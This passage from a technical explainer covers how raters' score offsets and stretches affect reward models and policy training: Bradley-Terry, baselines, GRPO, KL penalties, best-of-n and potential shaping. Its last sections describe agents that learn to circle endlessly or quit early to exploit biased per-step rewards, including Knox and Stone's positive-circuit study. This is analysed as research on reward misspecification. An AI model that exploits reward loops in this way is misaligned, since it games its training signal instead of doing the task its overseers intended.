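If the average offset is the same for every kind of answer, it goes into the intercept and does no harm. But suppose that answer A goes only to the strict rater, who gives it a 6, and answer B only to the lenient rater, who gives it an 8. A reward model fitted to these two scores puts B two points ahead, although A is really two points better, because the raters' offsets differ by four points. If answers like A always go to the strict rater, collecting more ratings makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

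Random assignment removes the systematic part of this error. If every answer is equally likely to go to either rater, the average offset is zero for every kind of answer. The two points a rater adds or subtracts become noise with a variance of 4, so the developer needs more ratings to reach the same precision.

Real assignments may fall in between. Suppose the strict rater scores 70% of one model's answers and 30% of another's, and the lenient rater scores the rest. The average offset is −0.8 for the first model and +0.8 for the second, a false gap of 1.6 points. If the first model's answers were really one point better, the learned reward would rate them 0.6 points lower than the second model's.

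### Topic, language and source model

A reward model usually receives only the prompt and the answer, so it has no direct information about the rater. It can still learn a rater's offset through any feature of the text that correlates with who rated it. A developer might send medical questions to doctors and legal questions to lawyers, and one profession might be stricter. Portuguese answers need raters who read Portuguese. A new model's answers may go to a different team of raters, months after an old model's, and the two sets of answers differ recognisably in length, formatting and phrasing. In all these cases, the reward model predicts the recorded scores better if it gives lower rewards to the kinds of text that stricter raters scored.

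Topic and language usually depend on the prompt, so an error tied to either shifts the rewards of all answers to that prompt together without changing their order. Such an error matters when a developer compares answers to different prompts. An error tied to the style of a source model is more harmful, because it can change which of two answers to the same prompt gets the higher reward.

Outsiders can seldom check for this. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note that preference datasets do not reliably identify the raters and often lack detailed records of who received which task. PRISM, the dataset of ratings from 75 countries, does identify its raters. Raj tested whether six characteristics, including age, region and fluency in English, predicted how lenient a PRISM rater was. Only gender had a statistically clear effect, and it explained less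 than 2% of the variation. A reward model that picked up such characteristics from the text would therefore learn little about the offsets in PRISM. Errors from topic or source model are still possible, because they depend on how a project assigns work to raters.

The way ratings are collected can prevent some of the problem. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated answers, about 1,000 annotators each scored both answers to a prompt one after the other. An annotator's offset shifts both scores, so the difference between them stays the same. Up to five annotators rated each answer, and the dataset kept the three ratings that agreed most closely. This tends to drop a lone strict rater, but it would also drop a lone accurate rater among lenient ones.

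### Bradley-Terry and the shared offset

When developers train on comparisons instead of scores, they usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that one item beats another. As Lambert explains, it gives each item a hidden strength p, which must be positive. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

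Writing each strength as p = eʳ allows the reward r to take any value, positive or negative. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability that a rater chooses A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's is one unit higher, and 95% if A's is three units higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

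Now suppose that a rater forms a private score for each answer and chooses between them according to this formula, with one point counting as one unit. The reference scores for A and B are 8 and 6, so a rater without an offset prefers A 88% of the time. The strict rater's private scores are 6 and 4, and the lenient rater's are 10 and 8. Both also prefer A 88% of the time, because the offset b cancels when the scores are subtracted, (q_A + b) − (q_B + b) = q_A − q_B. A stretch does not cancel, so the rater who spreads answers out, with private scores of 9 and 6, has a difference of three points and prefers A 95% of the time.

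The offset cancels only if it is the same for both answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider raters whose preferences change under stress, and write each reward as a function of the answer and the rater's state. If stress lowered a rater's opinion of both answers equally, it would not affect the choice. If it made a soothing answer more attractive than a measured one, the effect would remain in the difference between the two rewards. It could also survive averaging over many raters who work under the same conditions. They propose this as a hypothesis and present no data on whether it happens.

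### The free constant

The formula contains only differences between rewards, so comparisons cannot determine the level of the learned reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this applies to each prompt separately. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, then r(x, y) + C(x) fits the data equally well for any prompt-specific constant C(x). For example, suppose a reward model gives two answers to a coding question scores of 3 and 1, and two answers to a history question scores of 2 and 0. Adding 10 to both history scores changes none of the predicted choices, but both history answers now score higher than both coding answers.

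This caused a problem for Eisenstein and colleagues, who wanted to combine several reward models, for instance by taking the lowest of their scores for each answer. Suppose one model gives A and B rewards of 3 and 1, and another gives them −5 and −4. The lowest score always comes from the second model because its level is lower. They therefore penalised the square of the sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pushes the two rewards towards opposite values, so that 3 and 1 become something like 1 and −1. They note that reward models trained on scores for individual answers don't need this adjustment, since the scores determine the level.

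Hong and colleagues apply a looser constraint, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. During training, a reward model processes the data in small groups called batches. Their method adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average reward in the batch)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising all the rewards by 10 now increases the penalty, so the overall level is no longer arbitrary. But if the rewards for one prompt go up by 3 and those for another in the same batch go down by 3, the penalty stays the same. Training mixes the prompts into different batches, which discourages such shifts a little, though much less than a penalty on each pair would.

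Hong and colleagues designed the method to limit extreme rewards. They found that ordinary Bradley-Terry training keeps increasing the differences between the model's internal representations of chosen and rejected answers. They attribute poor performance on new data to the growing spread in the size of these representations. With the penalty, their reward models with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) gained more than 5% in accuracy on difficult comparisons. A policy trained on the new reward wrote answers that were 40% shorter and won 7% more often on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test in which an LLM judge compares answers. These results don't measure the effect of rater severity. The method gives the reward a zero point, but a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean an answer is acceptable, because a batch of terrible answers can also average zero.

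Adding imaginary results to the data also limits extreme values, but it does not always fix the level either. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) compares two versions of this method. Adding fractional wins and losses to each real match-up pulls the competitors' strengths closer together but leaves their common level free. Adding results against an imaginary opponent of known strength pulls every competitor towards that strength. The imaginary opponent works rather like an anchor answer with a fixed score.

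### Prompt levels in practice

A reward model trained on comparisons could in principle set the overall level of its scores for each prompt arbitrarily. But one network scores every prompt and answer, so what it learns from one prompt affects its scores for others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives this as a reason the classical theory, which treats each competitor's strength as a separate number, does not apply directly to reward models.

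*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether the levels contain useful information. It used answers from *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset in which contractors rated the helpfulness of four answers to each prompt from 0 to 4. Six existing reward models scored the answers to 378 prompts, and the researchers kept the top-scoring 30% of answers across all prompts, as a developer might when selecting training data. They then subtracted each prompt's average reward, estimated from separate reference answers, and selected again. The subtraction left the order of answers within every prompt unchanged, but the average human rating of the selected answers fell by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The largest fall was for a model trained only on comparisons, so its levels were informative even though its training objective did not require them to be.

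Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that least squares does use the level of the ratings, because it pulls the average reward for each prompt towards that prompt's average rating. To test whether this helps, they trained small reward models on 5,239 prompts in three ways. One group received the correct average rating for each prompt, another received the average from a different prompt, and a third learned only the differences between answers to the same prompt. With the correct averages, the larger models selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than when they learned differences alone, and 0.111 points higher than with the swapped averages. Their accuracy within prompts was slightly lower, at 75.3% compared with 76.1% for the models trained on differences.

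The same pull makes regression sensitive to raters. If a strict rater scored all four answers to a prompt, the prompt's average would be too low, and training would lower the reward to match. This would resemble the swapped averages on a smaller scale, although Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not vary rater severity. They also have not shown that better selection leads to a better final model. A preliminary test of fine-tuning on the selected data found no difference.

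### Pairs built from different raters' scores

Developers who turn ratings into pairs lose the protection of comparisons if the two scores come from different raters. With offsets b₁ for the rater of A and b₂ for the rater of B, the difference becomes

(q_A + b₁) − (q_B + b₂) = (q_A − q_B) + (b₁ − b₂)

The last term is zero only when the two raters are equally severe. If the strict and lenient raters each have an equal chance of scoring A, and separately of scoring B, four combinations are equally likely:

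| Rater of A | Rater of B | Scores for A and B | Preferred answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 6, 4 | A | 2 |
| Lenient | Lenient | 10, 8 | A | 2 |
| Lenient | Strict | 10, 4 | A | 6 |
| Strict | Lenient | 6, 8 | B | 2 |

A quarter of the pairs have the wrong winner, and another quarter have a margin three times too large. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to many such pairs would still rank A higher, because A wins 75% of the time. But except near the ends of the scale, A would win 75% of the time with any true lead of less than four points, so the model would give the same reward difference for a lead of one point as for a lead of three. Without random assignment, every pair could have the wrong winner, as would happen if the strict rater always scored answers like A and the lenient rater always scored answers like B.

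The simplest precaution is to build each pair from scores by the same rater. Otherwise the developer has to correct the scores for each rater's severity before converting them into pairs.

### Ratings and comparisons in machine translation

An early study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), tested both ratings and pairwise preferences from start to finish. It collected 800 English translations of 400 German sentences from TED talks, two for each sentence. Sixteen students rated individual translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others chose between the two translations in each pair or stated no preference.

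The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement was similarly low for ratings (.2308) and choices (.2385). Standardising each person's ratings, as described in the previous section, raised agreement on them to .2820. Standardising changes only offset and stretch, so some of the original disagreement must have come from differences in how people used the scale.

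A constant offset does not affect pairwise choices, so the students' disagreement over them must have had other causes, although Kreutzer and colleagues saw it as a disadvantage that such choices cannot be standardised. The students said they had trouble choosing between two similar translations, or two similarly bad ones.

A later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), cited alphas of .51 for ratings and .39 for choices as evidence that people rate more reliably than they compare. Those figures come from the same study, after it excluded the students who were least consistent with themselves. That left eight of the 16 who gave ratings and five of the 14 who made choices. Before the exclusions, the two tasks were about equally reliable.

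The 2018 study then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, using least squares for the standardised ratings and Bradley-Terry for the choices. The researchers tested each model by correlating its rewards with the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a reference translation, so a good model should show a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −.2193 for the ratings model and −.1310 for the choices model. Both are weak, which the researchers attributed to the small amount of data.

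Finally, they used each reward model to train a translation system and measured the results with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. The original system scored 27.0. Training with the reward from ratings raised the score to 28.1, and training with the reward from choices raised it to 27.8. Training directly on the logged ratings, without a reward model, gave 27.5.

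Ratings therefore did somewhat better in this study, but only after standardisation. The 800 rated translations also gave the reward model more to learn from than the 400 pairs did. Today's reward models start from large pretrained language models and learn from far more data, so these results are a poor guide to which format works better now.

### HelpSteer2-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer comparison with more closely matched data, using prompts and answers from HelpSteer2. Annotators first scored each of two answers on five-point scales, then chose the better one and stated whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five annotators judged most pairs. The researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed or had no clear preference, leaving 7,118.

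They trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on the scores and on the choices, and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. Least squares on the helpfulness scores gave 93.0%. Bradley-Terry training on the choices gave 91.5%, both in its ordinary form and with a margin for the strength of the preference, as Meta used for Llama 2. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so that clear differences counted more, raised the result to 92.7%.

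Wang and colleagues concluded that format matters little if training makes full use of what the annotators recorded. The two kinds of data also complemented each other. A model first fitted to the scores and then given Bradley-Terry training with weighted losses reached 93.7%, and further adjusting its weights raised this to 94.1%.

In early experiments, pairs derived from scores worked less well for training than real choices, and the researchers found them "comparatively lackluster." This may be partly because the five-point scale hid some preferences. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases, even though the same people had scored both answers.

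The study provides little evidence about what happens when strict and lenient raters score different answers. Each annotator judged both answers in a pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments. RewardBench also compares only answers to the same prompt, so an error that shifts the reward for every answer to a prompt by the same amount would not show up in the results.

### Reward models with a rater term

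In principle, a developer could estimate the offsets while training the reward model. The developer would model each recorded score as the sum of a reward for the answer and an offset for the rater, then drop the offset when scoring new answers. As with the Rasch model, this works only if the raters have scored some of the same answers.

Raj's PEBS comes close to this, but it leaves the reward model unchanged, so it cannot undo a preference for a topic or style that the model has already learned from pooled data. Raj also tested how well the corrected rewards predicted choices between new pairs of answers. The Bradley-Terry loss fell by 5.7% on average, though most of the improvement came from a small share of people. Raj associates the improvement with people who had unusual offsets, which is hard to reconcile with the formula because an offset cancels when the same person judges both answers.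 The correction for each rater's stretch seems a more likely cause.

Other recent methods add different terms. Raj mentions one from 2025 that models how rationally a rater chooses in a given context, and another from 2026 that learns typical kinds of user. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) adapts the kind of statistical model that examination boards use. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a list, and the probability of a pass depends on

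a × (z − b)

Here z is the quality of the answer, b is the difficulty of the criterion, and a describes how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. If a is 1 for every criterion and the probability follows the usual logistic curve, this is a Rasch model. The model has no term for the judge, so if a judge applies every criterion more strictly, the criteria will appear more difficult. That is harmless when one judge scores everything, but the model would not correct for differences between several judges.

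### What a comparison leaves out

Comparing every pair of answers also takes more work than rating each one when a prompt has many answers. Four answers need four ratings or six comparisons, and ten answers need ten ratings or 45 comparisons. HelpSteer uses ratings partly for this reason.

A single choice also does not record how much better the rater thought the chosen answer was. A rater who prefers an excellent answer to a terrible one produces the same label as a rater who barely prefers one good answer to another. Repeated comparisons recover some of this information, because choices are more divided when the difference is small. But most pairs have only a few labels, so the reward model has to infer the size of the difference from choices between other, similar answers. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer measures this more directly. An offset still cancels in these ratings,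 but a stretch does not, since some people call almost every difference large.

Comparisons also don't record whether either answer is acceptable, since a rater can prefer one of two dangerous answers just as easily as one of two excellent ones. HelpSteer2-Preference let annotators mark a pair as having no valid answer but excluded those judgments from the training data. The paper's best model, which was trained on comparisons in its last stage, gave rewards from −33.5 to about 2.7 on RewardBench, and a single reward in that range has no meaning without other answers to the same prompt. Rewards from the model trained on scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful, so that model is more suitable for selecting answers above a fixed standard. But that standard comes from the raters, and if they were all too strict, the model's rewards would be too low.

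## Why a constant offset usually leaves the trained policy unchanged

If a lenient rater adds two points to every score, a reward model fitted to those scores will score every answer about two points too high. Training a policy on this reward raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others. Since the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt must add up to 1, two extra points for every answer can't make them all more probable. The argument is simplest when the policy writes one complete answer that receives one score, and the same rater or reward model scores all the answers to the prompt.

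### The policy gradient

Training tries to maximise the average reward of the policy's answers. The gradient of that average describes how it responds to a small change in each of the policy's parameters, and training moves the parameters in the direction that increases it. Write π(y) for the probability of answer y and r(y) for its reward. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this kind, relies on the formula

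gradient = Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇log π(y)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and ∇log π(y) is the direction of parameter change that makes y more probable. A language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so the algorithm samples some from the policy and averages r(y) × ∇log π(y) over them.

If a rater adds b to every reward, the formula gains an extra term:

b × Σ π(y) × ∇log π(y) = b × Σ ∇π(y) = b × ∇1 = 0

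The first step holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity. The result is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Han and Hu (2026) give this derivation in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* and allow the constant to differ from prompt to prompt.

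Suppose a policy chooses between answers A and B with probability one half each, and their reference scores are 8 and 6. The policy's only parameter is the log-odds of A, log(P(A)/P(B)). At equal probabilities, ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so sampling A gives an update of 8 × 0.5 = 4 and sampling B gives 6 × (−0.5) = −3. The average update is 0.5, which moves the policy towards A.

| Rater | Scores for A, B | Update if the policy samples A | Update if it samples B | Average update | Standard deviation |
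|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8, 6 | 4 | −3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Strict | 6, 4 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Lenient | 10, 8 | 5 | −4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Reference, minus 7 | 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average update is the same for all three raters, but the noise around it differs. To estimate the average with a standard error of 0.1, the algorithm would need 1,225 samples with the reference scores, 625 with the strict rater's and 2,025 with the lenient rater's. Strictness helps here only because it brings the scores closer to zero. If a rater subtracted 14 points, the scores would be −6 and −8, and the standard deviation would be 3.5 again, as with the reference scores.

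### Baselines

Subtracting 7 from both scores removes the noise in this example. The number subtracted is called a baseline, and by the same derivation, it does not change the average update as long as it does not depend on which answer the policy sampled. Weaver (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best constant baseline is the long-run average reward in the limit of an unbiased gradient estimate.

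For a single prompt, the average reward is not always the least noisy baseline. If the policy already picks A 80% of the time, the average is 7.6, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.48, while a baseline of 6.4 removes all the noise. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives the best baseline for training language models, an average of the rewards that gives more weight to answers with a larger ∇log π. Han and Hu point out that ∇log π grows with answer length, which often correlates with reward, so the plain average may be far from the best choice. A rater's offset shifts both baselines by the same amount, so subtracting either one removes the offset.

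The baseline has to come from the same rater's scores. Suppose a developer fixes it at 7 because the reference scores average 7. The strict rater's 6 and 4 then become −1 and −3, and the lenient rater's 10 and 8 become 3 and 1. The average update is still 0.5 for both raters, but individual updates have a standard deviation of 1. If the developer instead subtracts each rater's own average, both sets of scores become 1 and −1, and every update is the same for the two raters.

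A common way to get such a baseline is to sample several answers to the same prompt. In the leave-one-out method, the baseline for each answer is the average score of the others. With scores of 8, 6 and 4, the baseline for the first answer is 5, and the three answers get 3, 0 and −3. Subtracting the average of the whole group instead gives 2, 0 and −2. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the two sets of results always differ by the same factor for a given group size, here two thirds, so a change in the step size can make up for the difference. Adding a constant to all the scores changes neither set of results.

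### When the noise affects where training ends

Without a baseline that follows the rater, the extra noise can slow training and also push the policy toward worse answers, because each update affects which answers the policy samples and trains on next. Suppose training multiplies each update by a step size of 0.5, and the first answer the policy samples is B. A's probability then falls from 50% to 27% with the strict rater's raw scores and to 12% with the lenient rater's. All of the raw scores are positive, so sampling B makes the policy more likely to sample B again, even though it is the worse answer. With the average score subtracted, A's probability rises to 56%.

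Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this committal behaviour. In one experiment, an algorithm repeatedly chose between two options with rewards of 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1, which has the same effect as a lenient rater who adds one point to both rewards. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the share of runs that settled on the worse option rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

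They also separated this effect from the amount of noise. On a task with three options, they compared two baselines, one above and one below the baseline that minimizes variance, at equal distances from it so that the updates had the same variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best option, but some runs with the lower one settled on the second best. Raising every reward has the same effect as lowering the baseline, so leniency carries more of this risk than strictness.

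These experiments used natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled option and so takes very large steps after rare choices. Chung and colleagues proved that this method can stay on the worse option forever. They proved a more favourable result for the ordinary policy gradient, although low baselines led to committal behaviour there too. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, with a suitable step size, natural policy gradient reaches the best option with probability 1 if the baseline is the policy's current average reward. When the policy almost always picks one option, the average is close to that option's reward, so picking it again changes the policy little. The rater's offset shifts this baseline and the rewards equally, so subtracting the baseline cancels the offset and removes the danger from leniency.

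### Group-standardised rewards

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, also divides by the group's standard deviation after subtracting the group's average, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes. This turns the scores for each prompt into z-scores, so answers A, B and C get 1, 0 and −1 whether the scores come from the reference, the strict rater, the lenient rater or the rater who stretches the scale.

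*ViRA* (2026) proves that the result is the same for any offset and any positive stretch, even if the offset and stretch differ from group to group. A developer could therefore send different prompts to different raters, as long as one rater scores all the answers to each prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts would remove only a stretch that all the raters share.

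Centring and standardising cancel only shifts and stretches, so they do not remove a curved scale, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes. The harsh rater who turned 8, 6 and 4 into 6.4, 3.6 and 1.6 would produce standardised scores of 1.05, −0.11 and −0.94, so training would push slightly against answer B instead of leaving it alone.

In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the cancellation on scores from an LLM grader. They kept the answers and the policy fixed, changed the scores (for example by tripling them and subtracting 2), and recalculated the updates. The old and new updates had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9995, where 1 means exactly the same direction. This mostly confirms the algebra. But random disagreement did not cancel. When the same grader scored the same answers twice, the two sets of scores gave updates that opposed each other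 in 3.5% of the groups that their filtering method accepted for training and 11.8% of those it rejected.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a cost, because it discards the size of the differences within a group. With two answers per group, only the sign of the difference remains, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Scores of 8 and 6 then have the same effect as scores of 7.1 and 7. (If all the scores in a group are equal, there is nothing to learn from either way.)

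Liu and colleagues found that the division also gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. Suppose a policy solves one maths problem in four of eight attempts and another in one of eight. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, if the contrasts between right and wrong answers are equally clear, the harder problem's update is 44% as large as the other's after subtracting the average, and 66% as large after dividing as well. Liu and colleagues therefore propose Dr. GRPO, a version without the division. Offsets still cancel in Dr. GRPO, but a rater who stretches the scale by 1.5 makes every update 1.5 times as large.

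### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Developers often add a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model they started with. This discourages the policy from producing unusual answers on which the reward model is unreliable. The objective is

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

The KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximises this objective:

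π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Adding b to every reward multiplies each exp(r(y) / β) by exp(b / β). It multiplies Z by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. The odds of A over B are

(π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

With equal starting probabilities, β = 2 and scores of 8 and 6, the odds in favor of A are exp(1), or about 2.72, which gives A a probability of 73%. Scores of 6 and 4 or of 10 and 8 give the same result because the difference is still two points. If a rater stretches the scale twofold, the difference becomes four points and the odds rise to exp(2), or about 7.39, which gives A a probability of 88%. Doubling β to 4 would bring the odds back to 2.72, so stretching the scale has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

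Group standardisation divides the rewards by their standard deviation σ, which, according to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), has the same effect as changing this penalty's strength from β to β × σ. If a rater doubles all the differences between scores, σ also doubles, so the balance between reward and penalty stays the same.

The cancellation also means it doesn't matter that reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary level for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same best policy under the penalty if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Training the policy involves comparing answers to the same coding question, but never comparing them with answers about history. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The unknown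 Z cancels in each pair, so a rater's constant offset never enters the calculation.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use a reward without changing the policy's parameters. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, so offsets, stretches and curved scales don't change the choice unless clipping or rounding creates ties. If a model produces A and B equally often, the best of four answers will be A in 15 of 16 cases with any rater who scores A above B.

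*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives two formulas for best-of-n sampling that contain no reward values. If ties are negligible, the best of n answers beats a single new answer from the same model with probability n / (n + 1), as judged by the same reward. For n = 4, this is 80%. The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the original model is log n − (n − 1) / n, or about 0.64 for n = 4.

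The second formula assumes that the model has very many possible answers. With only A and B, the true divergence is 0.46 at n = 4 and cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69) for any n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes the same levelling-off and proposes a better estimate for such cases.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a softened version of best-of-n sampling in which the size of the reward differences matters again. The rule picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(reward / temperature). Adding a constant to every reward therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, while stretching the rewards changes them, just as under the KL penalty. Lower temperatures favour higher rewards more strongly, and as the temperature approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n sampling.

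### Reward changes that preserve the best policy

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward changes are harmless in a more general setting, where an agent moves through a series of states, choosing an action in each and receiving a reward at each step. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

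One harmless change is potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s) and replaces the reward for a step from s to s′ with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the amount added for entering a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it. Only the term for the starting state remains, and the agent can't influence that. A rater's constant offset b is a special case. If the prompt is treated as the starting state and the whole answer as one action that ends the episode, setting Φ to −b for the prompt and 0 for the end state adds exactly b to the reward of every answer.

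Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number also preserves the best policies, as does moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Other changes preserve them too, because the best actions in each state only have to remain the best. For example, if the policy gives a single answer and there is no penalty, a rater could change the scores of A, B and C from 8, 6 and 4 to 8, 1 and 5, and always choosing A would still be optimal.

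Fewer changes to the reward preserve policies that deliberately keep some randomness, such as those trained with a bonus for varied behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping and moving reward between outcomes preserve these policies, but that rescaling in general does not. This agrees with the earlier calculation for the KL penalty, where an offset cancelled but rescaling did not.

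They also caution that real training may never reach the best policy, so it may be wiser to preserve the order of all policies, not just the top one. A constant offset preserves this order because it adds b to the average reward of every policy.

These results depend on three assumptions. First, each complete answer must receive a single offset, because an offset on every step would give longer answers a larger total offset. Second, the answers must come from the policy being updated, or the algorithm must fully correct for the difference. Third, the same rater must score all the answers that training compares. If the strict rater scored A and the lenient rater scored B, the scores would be 6 and 8, and the average update would be −0.5, towards the worse answer.

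## Cases where a constant offset changes what is learned

A constant offset cancels in policy training when every alternative receives it once, as when a rater scores only finished answers. If the rater scores each step of a task, the offset is added at every step, so its total depends on how many steps the policy takes. The policy can then learn to prolong the task under a lenient rater, or to give up early under a strict one. A constant offset can also change what is learned when training starts from a fixed guess about future rewards or reuses answers from an older policy.

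### Reaching the goal, circling and quitting

Suppose a robot has three options. It can walk to a goal in three steps, each with a reference score of 1; circle forever, scoring 0 on every step; or quit in one step that scores 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, walking to the goal is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² ≈ 2.85, while circling and quitting are worth 0.

A rater who adds b to the reward at every step raises the discounted total by b × (1 + γ + γ² + …), with one term for each step. With γ = 0.95, the increase is b for quitting, 2.85b for reaching the goal and 20b for circling forever, since the infinite sum equals 1 / (1 − γ).

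| Behaviour | Reference | Lenient rater (adds 0.5) | Strict rater (subtracts 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 2.85 | 4.28 | −2.85 |
| Circling for ever | 0 | 10 | −40 |
| Quitting | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |

The best policy is to circle under the lenient rater and to quit under the strict one, where one bad score lowers the total less than three do. Both raters still score a step towards the goal one point above any other step. In this example, circling becomes the best policy when leniency exceeds about 0.17 points, and quitting does when severity exceeds about 1.54 points.

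The offset needed to make circling score higher than going to the goal depends strongly on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0, the robot considers only its next score, which is 1 + b towards the goal and b otherwise, so the offset b does not affect its choice. At γ = 0.5, circling has the higher total only if the offset is above 7. Without discounting (γ = 1), any positive offset gives circling an infinite total.

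*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explains the failure in terms of potential shaping, the harmless kind of reward change described in the previous section. Adding b to every step is potential shaping if the task never ends. If it does end, the final state must have zero potential, so the last step must receive b / (1 − γ) instead of b. For the lenient rater, this is 10 points, as much as the robot would have collected by going on for ever. All three behaviours would then gain exactly 10 points, and the goal would be best again. But a real rater who is half a point too generous adds only half a point to the last step.

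In such tasks, a score of zero means that a step is worth as much as having already stopped, but few raters have this in mind when they choose a score.

### Human trainers and positive circuits

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) connected this problem with the fact that people who train software agents mostly give praise. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone found the same tendency in 45 of 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, and the remaining person gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, yet their trainers gave more praise than criticism.

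If most feedback is positive, an agent can probably find some loop of actions with a positive total reward, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. With no discounting, an agent that maximises its total reward will repeat the loop and never reach the goal, however large the reward for reaching it. A discount factor slightly below 1 may not help, because at 0.99 a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is still worth about 50.

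Knox and Stone first tested this on the car task, in which the car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed. Using 19 reward models, each fitted to one trainer's feedback, they trained agents at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet for all 19 models, agents earned more predicted human reward per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched the agents from five of the models, and all five drove in circuits.

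The trainers in that test had originally taught agents that maximized only the next reward, and they might have behaved differently with an agent that also took later rewards into account. So in a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained an agent live, with one of five discount factors. The agent had to cross a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Trainers pressed one key for reward and another for punishment, without knowing that the software recorded these as 1 and −1. A session ended after 300 steps or five visits to the goal.

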